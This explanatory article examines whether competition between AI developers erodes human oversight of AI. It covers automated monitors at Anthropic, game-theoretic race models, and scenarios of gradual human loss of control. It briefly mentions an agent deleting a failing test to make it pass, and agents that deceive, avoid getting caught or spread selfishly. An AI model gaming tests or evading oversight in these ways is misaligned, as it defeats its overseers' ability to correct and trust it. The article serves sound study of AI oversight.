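# Human Oversight of AI Under Competitive Pressure, and AI Tools That Assist It

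## What overseeing AI involves, and how much AI work is now done by AI

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is people's ability to see what an AI system is doing, judge it and step in, whether or not they approve each action. It includes testing a model before a company sells it, monitoring the model while it runs, and investigating when something goes wrong. Several laws and standards call for human oversight, including the EU's AI Act, but Manheim and Homewood (2025) warn in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that such texts may write vague and inconsistent ideas of oversight into the rules. Oversight has become a more pressing subject because AI systems now do much of the work of building newer AI systems, inside companies that compete to have the most capable one. Checking takes time and money, so a company that checks less may build a more capable system sooner. People disagree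 about whether that pressure weakens human oversight, and about whether AI tools can do the checking that people no longer have time for.

The AI developers in question are the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They increasingly sell and use agents, which are AI systems that use tools and computers to carry out multi-step tasks on their own. When asked for code, a chatbot returns it and a person decides what to do with it, while an agent opens and changes files, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again, perhaps for hours. A person can oversee a chatbot largely by reading its answers, but an agent has already taken many actions by the time anyone reads its output.

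This matters more because developers can't be sure of a system's alignment, the degree to which it pursues what its developers and users intend. An agent told to make a failing test pass might repair the program or delete the test. In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of its internal automation, Anthropic acknowledged rare cases of misalignment in today's models and worried that they could become more frequent and harder to understand as models build their successors.

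### Before release, during use and afterwards

Before release, developers and outside evaluators oversee a model by testing it on dangerous or tempting tasks. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to make the model fail. Developers can still change the model or hold it back at this stage, before anyone depends on it. But testers can only try the situations they think of.

Overseeing an AI system in use means watching it work and having some way to stop it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, covers how the company does this with its own agents. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out, usually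 within seconds. It analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or a little over 20,000. These figures don't measure how many actions it wrongly let through.

After an AI system has acted, people oversee it by going through the records of what it did, working out why, repairing any damage and changing the rules. Anthropic's second monitoring system, used at this stage, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts (written records of agents' work) a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a person. Later review can catch problems that are missed when each action is checked as it happens, because some trouble builds up slowly across several agents and looks harmless one step at a time.

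Checking of any kind does little good unless somebody can act on the result. A red team that finds a fault prevents nothing until a colleague fixes or blocks it. Manheim and Homewood build their terminology around this point, reserving "control" for measures that prevent failures before or during use, and "oversight" for review afterwards and for governance. They call the two together "supervision". Human oversight in the wide sense defined above includes everything they call supervision.

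### Approving each action, or being able to step in

AI agents can make too many decisions for people to approve each one in advance. Many people picture oversight as this kind of approval, which engineers call a human in the loop, and it may well be right for a few grave decisions. But spending ten seconds on each of the billion decisions that Anthropic's agents made in August would have taken more than 17,000 people working full time. The company had 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026).

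Human approval can also be a formality. Manheim and Homewood describe systems in which a person's whole job is to approve a decision that the software has in effect already made. The designers included the person only to meet a requirement, and did not build the system to take that person's judgement into account. Manheim and Homewood call this an "empty procedural shell", a phrase from earlier work on EU policy.

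The alternative is to let the system act while people keep the power to step in. Examples are an anomaly detector that alerts a person and a stop button that someone can press in time. Manheim and Homewood describe a range of arrangements, from a person making every substantive decision with the AI as an adviser to a person watching and intervening only when needed. Where a system sits on that range probably matters less than whether the person could change the outcome.

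Some machines don't need anyone to watch them. A fuel injector pump runs too fast for human supervision, so engineers set its limits in advance, which works because they know every situation the pump can encounter. Nobody can list every situation in advance for an AI agent with free access to a company's computers, so someone has to keep judging what it does.

Judging a system's work requires understanding it, and Manheim and Homewood think people too often take that understanding for granted. Sometimes an instrument supplies it, as a speedometer does for a driver with a poor sense of speed. Reading an agent's logs is useful only if the reader can work out what happened. Oversight can fail because people do not see what the system did, because they see it but cannot tell whether it was right, or because they can tell but cannot stop it. AI tools address the first two problems. An AI monitor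 is an AI system that reads another AI's actions or reasoning and flags suspicious cases for people. An oversight assistant helps a person judge another AI's work, for example by finding errors or gathering evidence. Neither tool prevents a manager from ignoring a warning because the release date is close.

### How far AI already builds AI

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and building their own more capable successors, with each generation speeding up the next. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote in 1964 that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. Researchers now use AI throughout their work. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's policy research centre CSET, reports that some observers see this as the early stages of recursive self-improvement, while others see the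 more mundane use of new tools in a process people still direct.

The clearest figures are for code. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its AI model, Claude, had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May. Before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic cautioned that lines of code measure quantity over quality, and that the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median answer was that they produced about 4 times as much with the company's best model as they would have with no AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, since developers tend to overestimate how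 much AI speeds them up.

The newest figures are larger and harder to interpret. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports, from Anthropic's filing for its sale of shares, that Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September 2026 and that the average daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. The increase since June does not show that engineers became more than five times faster over the summer, because the two figures may not measure the same thing. The June figure counted merged lines, whereas the filing, as Infobae observed, does not define a contribution or specify how much of the code goes into use without human changes. The figures also serve as advertising, since Anthropic sells Claude Code.

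Other companies report widely varying shares of code written with AI. Thubron, in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written*, lists Google at 75%, up from 25% in October 2024, and Microsoft at between 20% and 30%. Thubron cautions that some firms count new code while others count shipped code or any work that AI assisted, so ranking the companies by these figures means little. The figures do support the claim that the engineer's job is changing. At Anthropic, engineers mostly direct AI and review its work, and the company reports that human review has become a bottleneck.

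Writing code is only part of research, and the evidence on the rest is more mixed. Anthropic gives every new model the same task of making a small AI training program run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025 its model averaged a threefold speed-up, and by April 2026 a newer one reached about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In this task, though, people had set the goal and the measure of success beforehand.

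Choosing what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had chosen badly and gone on a detour. It showed models the work up to that point and had another copy of Claude judge whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. In a control group of 127 moments where the researcher's move was already strong, the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time.

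In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents' total running time was less than people's total working time. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, took the August figure to mean more than three days of research output for each human day. That overstates the finding, because the figure measures hours of effort, and an agent can work for hours without making progress. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to build a full automated researcher by March 2028.

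According to the same account, over the preceding six months more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents produced was high-level planning, and people still set priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. The division of labour looks similar among Claude Code's users. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions and reports that the person typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

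In its September measurements, Anthropic estimated how much of its AI research and development is led by AI. It used a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, works out a solution, tests it and deploys it without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that 26% of the work had reached AL4 by August, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% was at AL3 or above. None had reached AL5. The index is a prototype that Anthropic built from its own Slack messages and other internal documents, so the exact percentages are somewhat doubtful. The upward trend is less doubtful, and it matters for oversight because people move from directing the work to supervising it as tasks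 go from AL3 to AL4.

On 5 November, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an estimate of how much faster all this makes AI progress, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main result, as given in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or roughly two years of progress in one. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause this, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Researchers remained in charge and used the models mainly as research assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

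Staff using the company's most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure is probably higher than the 1.9 for the pace of progress partly because staff were optimistic, and partly because a researcher who writes code in a tenth of the time still has to wait for the experiment to finish. Both figures matter for oversight, because the pace of progress determines how soon the next, more capable system arrives, and output per person determines how much work there is to check. The models behind the speed-up were unreleased, so if a company ran a check only before public release, it would come too late for this work.

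Outsiders can verify little of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers, so competition is already limiting what people outside the company can see. METR also reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper that the research institute RAND published in October, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) concluded that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its successors. That agrees with what both companies report about themselves. But the conclusion covers only disclosed systems, and the same paper found no systematic reporting by the leading developers on how much of their research AI does, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how many improvements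 began as an AI's idea. Full recursive self-improvement is therefore unproven, but a partial loop, in which people choose the direction, is running now. Sarma and colleagues add that oversight of this loop matters because research agents have an insider's access to a developer's most sensitive code, data and models, and someone who compromised an agent could subtly influence later systems.

Anthropic expects that, without worldwide coordination, companies and governments will face difficult decisions about safety under competitive and geopolitical pressure. One view is that this pressure leads developers to abandon oversight because they face a collective action problem, in which each gains by cutting corners though all would be better off if none did. Another is that companies have their own reasons to keep oversight, since failures are expensive for whoever causes them. A third is that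 oversight can keep up even with self-improving AI, provided that AI does much of the monitoring. The disagreement is about five questions: whether competition makes companies weaken their safeguards, whether AI assistants help people judge the work of AI, whether AI monitors are reliable enough to watch agents, how much people can still check when AI works faster than they do, and whether laws and agreements can relieve the pressure.

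## The view that competition pushes oversight out

Oversight takes time, staff and computing power that an AI developer could otherwise use to get ahead. Testing a finished model delays its sale, and engineers who review agents' work have less time to build things themselves. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) treats safety research, capability research and serving customers as competing uses of the same chips. A company that does less oversight therefore has more resources for its next model.

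On this view, competition can push oversight out even if no one in the industry is careless. A chief executive might gladly keep every check if her competitors did the same, but then learn that one of them has halved its testing period. If she keeps hers, she will release later every time, and the most capable models will soon come from the company that tests least. Her checks would do nothing to make that company's models safer. She decides that a fairly careful company in the lead does more good than a very careful one with no customers, and cuts her own checks. Her competitors hear about it and reason the same way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls such race dynamics a "risk amplifier" because pressure to release systems before adequate testing makes every other kind of AI risk worse.

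### A game between two companies

Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic decisions, has a standard way to model this reasoning. The numbers below are made up for illustration. Two companies each decide whether to keep full oversight or cut it. If both keep it, they earn 3 each. If only one cuts it, that company gets ahead and earns 5 while the other earns 0. If both cut it, neither gets ahead, both have more accidents, and they earn 1 each. The table shows one company's earnings.

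| | Rival keeps oversight | Rival cuts oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps oversight | 3 | 0 |
| Company cuts oversight | 5 | 1 |

If the rival keeps its oversight, the company earns 5 by cutting its own and 3 by keeping it. If the rival cuts, the company earns 1 by cutting too and 0 by keeping its oversight. Cutting therefore earns more whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both cut and earn 1 each, although both would have earned 3 by keeping their oversight. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't solve it, because a company that believes its rival's promise still earns more by breaking its own.

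A penalty of 3 on any company that cuts oversight reverses the result. Cutting alone now brings 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 from keeping oversight. Cutting alongside the rival brings 1 − 3 = −2, less than the 0 from keeping oversight while the rival cuts. Each company does better by keeping oversight whatever its rival does, so both keep it and neither is penalized. The penalty has to be likely as well as large. If the authorities catch only half of the companies that cut, the average penalty is 1.5, and cutting alone brings 3.5, which is again more than the 3 from keeping oversight.

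People who accept this argument tend to look to governments. More than 1,300 computer scientists did so when they signed an open letter on pacing AI development, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). The problem is harder between countries because no higher authority can penalize them. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe that regulation can sometimes stop a race to the bottom within a state, but that this is difficult between states. They add that even responsible actors will disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious of them may determine the outcome for everyone.

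### Formal models of the race

Real companies differ in strength and choose how much oversight to keep. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models both features. In the model, n teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, or skill at building AI, which is a random number between 0 and µ. Each chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

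Teams value their own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. They value a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ sets how much skill matters compared with skimping on precautions, so a team gains little by skimping when µ is large.

When no team knows any capability, including its own, all choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, for an expected loss of ε/n. The team stops cutting safety when the gain and loss are equal, at s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if that number is above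 1. So safety falls as the number of teams grows and as they mind losing more, and it rises when capability matters more.

Armstrong and colleagues then vary what the teams know. If each knows only its own capability, strong teams can afford precautions and weak ones gamble. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, but it can afford only as much safety as its lead allows, and when the runner-up is close it gives up nearly all its precautions. Setting µ = 2 and e = 1 in their formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

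| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding three more teams raises the risk a lot in this example. Knowledge also raises it, which Armstrong and colleagues call surprising, though it adds little once there are five teams. With five teams that know nothing, halving the enmity e cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. Extra teams can occasionally reduce the risk. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. The reduction can be small. At e = 0.5 and µ = 4, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

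These percentages aren't forecasts, since µ and e are abstractions that nobody has measured for Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. In the model, each team also sets its safety only once and can't respond to what the others do.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) added time and imitation by simulating developers that race over many rounds and tend to copy whoever is doing well. A safe developer pays a cost in every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one pays nothing and moves at a higher speed s, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned. It also loses a round's income if others detect its conduct in that round. A third type starts safe and then does whatever its opponent did last.

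When the final prize is large and near, two safe developers share it at normal speed. Two unsafe ones share it s times as fast, but each loses its winnings to a setback with probability p. Both are therefore better off being safe when s(1 − p) is less than 1, that is, when p is above 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe developer racing against a safe one takes the whole prize, so unsafe conduct spreads by imitation unless p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them is what Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone, where the developers would all do better to be safe but mostly end up unsafe. Above 78%, the risk of a setback keeps them safe without regulation.

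Below 33%, the developers earn more by ignoring safety, and Han and colleagues conclude that regulation there could lower social welfare. But they measure welfare by the developers' average payoffs, which leaves out any harm an unsafe system might do to people outside the race. Counting that harm would lower the 33% threshold and widen the dilemma zone, so this part of the result is a weak argument against regulation.

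The distance to the prize also matters. At a 60% setback risk, unsafe developers dominate when the prize is near, but safe and reciprocating developers dominate when it is so far off that steady income counts for more. This counts against the view that all competition destroys safety, but it is worrying if automated research is bringing the prize closer. More competitors widen the dilemma zone, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one developer who ignores safety and wins. Models like this can't show how actual people and companies behave. That requires experiments such as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) and records such as Anthropic's changes to its safety policy.

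### Natural selection and gradual handover

Oversight might also disappear without anyone facing a clear choice about it. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection isn't limited to living things, but works wherever variants differ, later versions keep features of earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. AI agents could meet these conditions, since companies adapt them in different ways and copy the designs that do best. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures that would otherwise shape that development. Since natural selection also tends to produce selfish behaviour, he concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

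"Selfish" here describes a trait's effect and doesn't imply bad intent. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, calls an AI selfish if it helps people develop more intelligent systems that are harder to interpret, because this reduces human control.

Hendrycks describes a scenario in which a company gradually gives up oversight of its AI. At first people check the AI's outputs carefully. After months or years without needing a correction, "oversight will be removed in the name of efficiency". The company then stops giving detailed instructions for each advertising campaign and asks for a new one based on what worked before. Later it gives the AI access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Firms that hold back lose out to firms that don't. Hendrycks also argues that an agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told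 not to break it, so it tends to do better. Many generations of AI could pass within minutes, so these changes could happen far faster than evolution in nature.

He presents this as a speculative story, and the half about oversight is the more convincing one. It doesn't require a selfish AI, only managers who relax after a long good record, as managers ordinarily do. A good record is fair evidence about the tasks the AI has been doing but poor evidence about the wider tasks the company gives it next. The story also requires the record to be good, and Anthropic's monitor blocked more than 20,000 agent actions in August, so at least one developer has regular reminders of why it checks.

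The argument that competition will make AI agents selfish is weaker, because people do much of the selecting and a company has good reason to drop an agent that cheats it. But this protects only against harm that the company notices and suffers itself. An agent that deceives well, or that harms someone else, could still spread. Hendrycks doesn't think the outcome is inevitable, and he proposes countermeasures, including work on agents' motivations, limits on their actions, and institutions that encourage cooperation.

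In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) distinguish two ways competition can lower standards. Reckless companies or countries may grow faster and gain influence, even if nobody else changes their conduct. Conscientious ones may also lower their standards to keep up. Persuading the conscientious to keep their standards would therefore not be enough, because reckless competitors could still pull ahead.

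They also describe a gradual handover of influence to AI, drawing on scenarios by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues. In these scenarios, governments, businesses and cultural institutions pass tasks to AI systems that do them better. Each handover is voluntary and may make people better off. But the more these institutions can run without people, the less influence people have over them. Competition makes the process hard to stop, because whoever insists on keeping people involved falls behind. Human oversight could end this way without an accident or a decision to abolish it.

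MacAskill and Moorhouse think speed makes this problem urgent. They expect AI to drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, while people still think and meet at their usual speed. They compare this to a century of normal progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Under those conditions, a company could keep its oversight budget the same and still check a much smaller share of what happens. So far, AI has taken over more of the work of carrying out tasks than of other work, and people at Anthropic and OpenAI still set the research priorities.

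### What follows if the assumptions fail

This view assumes that oversight slows a company down, that rivals can see each other's choices, and that the first to arrive gains a lot. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND paper, presents a small model that is useful for testing the assumptions about speed and the prize. In the model, two countries each choose between a normal and an accelerated programme to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Accelerating means taking resources away from reducing risk. The first country to succeed receives A, and the other receives B. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the danger. If only one accelerates, the other still comes first with probability x, which is below one half.

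A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B), its extra chance of winning times the extra value of winning. If this gain is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain is 0.25 × 8 = 2, so a danger with c = 1 won't stop either country from accelerating. A danger with c = 3 will, provided that each country expects the other to hold back.

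If oversight doesn't slow anyone down, x rises to one half, the gain falls to zero, and even a slight danger is reason enough to be careful. Abraham and colleagues mention that this could happen if haste causes minor accidents and a public backlash stalls the hasty developer. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a market in which competition generally raises safety spending. Firms that build products on another company's AI model invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. But the company that supplies the model may invest too little, because it isn't fully compensated for the benefits of its safety work. AI developers are the suppliers here, so the result is more reassuring about the firms that use their models than about the developers.

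Oversight probably slows a company in some places and helps it in others. A monitor that stops an agent from deleting a database may well save the company more than it costs, but a month of testing for a rare catastrophe, most of whose victims would be outsiders, probably wouldn't. If so, competition would gradually remove the slow checks that mainly protect everyone else and keep the ones that protect the company. This claim is narrower than the usual version of the view, but it is still worrying.

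In the two-company game, a company does better by cutting oversight whatever its rival does, so it cuts even if it can't see its rival. Restraint, however, depends on firms being able to see each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can race, slow down or pause at any moment, while knowledge of how to build AI safely advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. They race when the danger is low and hold back out of self-interest when it is high. In between, they may do either. But if a firm can hide its newest system until release, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, and the longer the delay, the more tempting it is to race.

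This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model knowledge increases the danger. Their teams choose only once, so knowledge can only show them how close the race is. Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose repeatedly and can respond to each other. That is closer to the present situation, in which companies can study each other's released models but not the internal ones that METR found were behind Anthropic's faster progress. Hidden choices therefore make the outlook for oversight worse.

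MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the first to arrive would gain a great deal. A leader could secure scarce minerals, file patents on an unprecedented scale, or shape regulation in its own favour. When growth is accelerating, a fixed head start also produces an ever larger lead. In their toy example, the leader's economy is about 20 times the size of the follower's at one point and about 150 times at a later one, even though both are on the same growth path.

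In Gan's model, the contest for commercial leadership accounts for most of the added risk from racing. Three companies advance from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets the same research pace for all, they take 69 months and the risk is 4.1%. Removing only the contest for commercial leadership closes more than 90% of the gap between these risks, or 69% when the starting risk is 25%. If one company slows down alone, the risk falls much less than under the common rule, because its rivals only partly slow down.

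These numbers are somewhat doubtful, though the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into research, then set the pull of the prize at whatever strength produced that share. That pull therefore covers whatever the model's other forces can't explain and isn't a measurement of the prize's effect.

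If arriving first is worth little, most of the incentive to cut oversight disappears. Abraham and colleagues note that latecomers might benefit from the leader's work, perhaps more than the leader does. In Gan's idealised version of open source, every company publishes its findings immediately, so none can get ahead and all slow to the same pace.

A large prize isn't enough to make racing rational if the danger is also large. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an online essay, compares the value of winning with the harm of losing control of the AI. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, racing alone is worthwhile only when the chance of losing control is below 10%. Above that, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who do best by hunting a stag together but hunt rabbits instead if they doubt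 one another. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) adds that the sides may not be equally tempted to race, since a country in the lead can pause from a position of strength while one that trails is tempted to cut corners.

In a stag hunt, though, racing is still the best reply to a rival who races, so a false belief that the rival is racing can start a race that neither side wants. Rendall and colleagues see this danger between the United States and China. They find little sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they doubt that the United States has consistently raced either, because it has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if the idea that a race is under way becomes widely accepted.

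## The view that companies have good reasons to keep oversight

People who expect companies to keep oversight point out that it prevents losses, although most models of the race treat it mainly as a cost. An unsupervised AI system makes mistakes, and many of them lead to lost data, refunds and departing customers for the company that uses it. If a competitor's better-supervised system makes fewer mistakes, the competitor gains an advantage. Similarly, airlines compete hard, but few people think one would make money by skipping maintenance.

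The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that companies deploying AI have their own reason to supervise it, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world only as fast as people and organisations could adapt. They think AI is a tool that people can and should stay in control of, and that this takes neither drastic government action nor a technical breakthrough. They predict that controlling AI will make up a growing share of people's work.

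They don't expect every kind of oversight to survive. If a person has to approve each action, most of the benefit of automation disappears, and then either the person starts approving actions without checking them or a less safe competitor wins. On this point they are close to Hendrycks. They are confident in cheaper arrangements, such as monitoring a system and limiting what it can access.

### Unreliable agents and the people who check them

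The best evidence for the business case is that AI agents are still unreliable. Narayanan described his team's measurements in a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* If an agent succeeds on the same 70% of tasks every time, a company can hand over those tasks and keep the rest. If it instead has a 30% chance of failing on any task, someone has to check everything. Ordinary benchmarks give both agents the same score. His team measured consistency, along with how well agents handle small changes in their environment, whether they can detect their own failures, and whether anyone can undo the damage. Across models that three leading companies released over about two years, accuracy rose dramatically while reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. Narayanan adds that many companies rushed to automate and then ran into costs and even legal liability,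 for instance when an agent deleted a business's live data.

A company that deploys such agents without checks will probably regret it. But as agents become more reliable, the same check catches fewer mistakes and saves less money, which weakens any business case for oversight that depends on frequent mistakes. The remaining failures may still be just as disastrous.

In Persuasion's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes checking it, maintaining it and being accountable for it. Each takes roughly a third of the time, and AI has shortened only the writing. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, a 30-day project takes 21 days, and delivery takes up 10 of them, nearly half instead of a third. Narayanan thinks deciding and delivering have in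 fact expanded to fill the time saved.

This fits Anthropic's report that human review has become a bottleneck. But hurried managers also look for savings at bottlenecks, and Narayanan gives examples of people trying to get rid of the human part. He observes that AI companies want people to use agents as black boxes. AI researchers are tempted to automate peer review, which he calls a trap because it would give AI systems control over the direction of research. So the companies that use AI may want more supervision than the companies that sell it.

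### What automated AI research changes

The 2025 essay's argument also relied on companies adopting AI slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to transform the economy over decades, because companies have to build products around a model, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. This slow pace would leave time to work out how to supervise AI. They rejected scenarios of a sudden takeoff, in which AI would improve too fast for anyone to adapt.

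Their emphasis has since changed. In his July talk Narayanan called the framework correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation whose agenda begins with measuring progress towards self-improvement. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they want early warning of the effects of automated AI research. They still hold that the pace of human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI transforms society.

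Part of their reason is what they call a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked results, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended ones. Narayanan described a test of open-ended work in which his team gives agents a few thousand dollars and a research problem from a paper that scientists have written but not yet published. The agents can't look up the answer, and the judges have thought about the problem for months. In the first results, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test as models improve, and the result may not hold for long.

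Even if it does last, the developers are a special case, because a developer that uses its own model in its research doesn't have to design a product, persuade a customer or wait for a regulator. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that someone who wants to cause harm with AI needn't go through the slow process of organisational adoption. Developers can skip much of that process too, and outsiders see little of what they do with a model before its release. The business case is therefore weakest in the companies where automated research is furthest along.

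### The race to the top

Some people in the industry think competition can raise standards across all developers. In this "race to the top", one company adopts a safeguard and publicises it. Customers start asking its competitors why they have nothing similar. Researchers who care about safety prefer to work for the first company. Regulators see that the safeguard is practical and begin to expect it of everyone. Competitors adopt it to avoid looking worse, and the first company loses its advantage, which gives it a reason to look for a better safeguard.

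The two-company game shows what this requires. Suppose customers notice when only one company cuts oversight, and move business worth 2.5 to its rival. Cutting alone then brings 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, which is less than the 3 each company earns when both keep oversight. Keeping oversight while the rival cuts brings 0 + 2.5 = 2.5, which is more than the 1 each earns when both cut. Both companies therefore keep oversight without a regulator. The threat of losing customers is enough, even though neither company makes extra money from being safe.

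The usual example is the safety framework, a policy in which a developer publishes the protections it will have in place at each level of AI capability. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, hoping it would start a race to the top. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. By 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with a framework, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. That year, California passed a law requiring large developers to publish one.

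This is evidence against the idea that no company will commit to anything until all its rivals do. Direct competitors took up the same practice within about a year and a half. A published framework also gives staff, journalists and outside evaluators something to hold a company to.

It is weaker evidence that competition was responsible. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and several of the twelve frameworks came out within weeks of that deadline. Government pressure may have mattered as much as customers did.

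Adoption also doesn't show that the frameworks are equally good or that companies obey them. In Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, Andrew Maynard finds the companies surprisingly diligent in mapping the risks of their systems, but their frameworks diverge and the companies choose which risks to prioritise. Publishing a framework is also easier than following it when that would delay a launch while a rival goes ahead, and a company can rewrite its framework at that point.

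Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to think that voluntary standards are not enough. According to Hindustan Times' *Heed Amodei and Altman, frame AI regulations now*, he said in September 2026 that every AI developer should be required to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as staff. He would have no need to ask for this if customers and staff could bring it about. That weakens a possible reply, that the race to the top is working because a leading company is asking regulators to hold its rivals to a higher standard. He probably wants common rules for the reason given in Financial Express' *Who will put on the brakes first?*, which is that a company that tested for longer wouldn't lose its lead to a rival.

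### Failures that buyers do not see

The main objection to the business case is that buyers reward companies only for preventing failures that buyers can see and that hurt them. A firm that buys an AI agent cares whether the agent deletes the firm's files. It has much less reason to care whether the developer monitors the agents building the next model, and it has no good way to find out. Yet failures of that internal oversight could do the most harm to everyone else.

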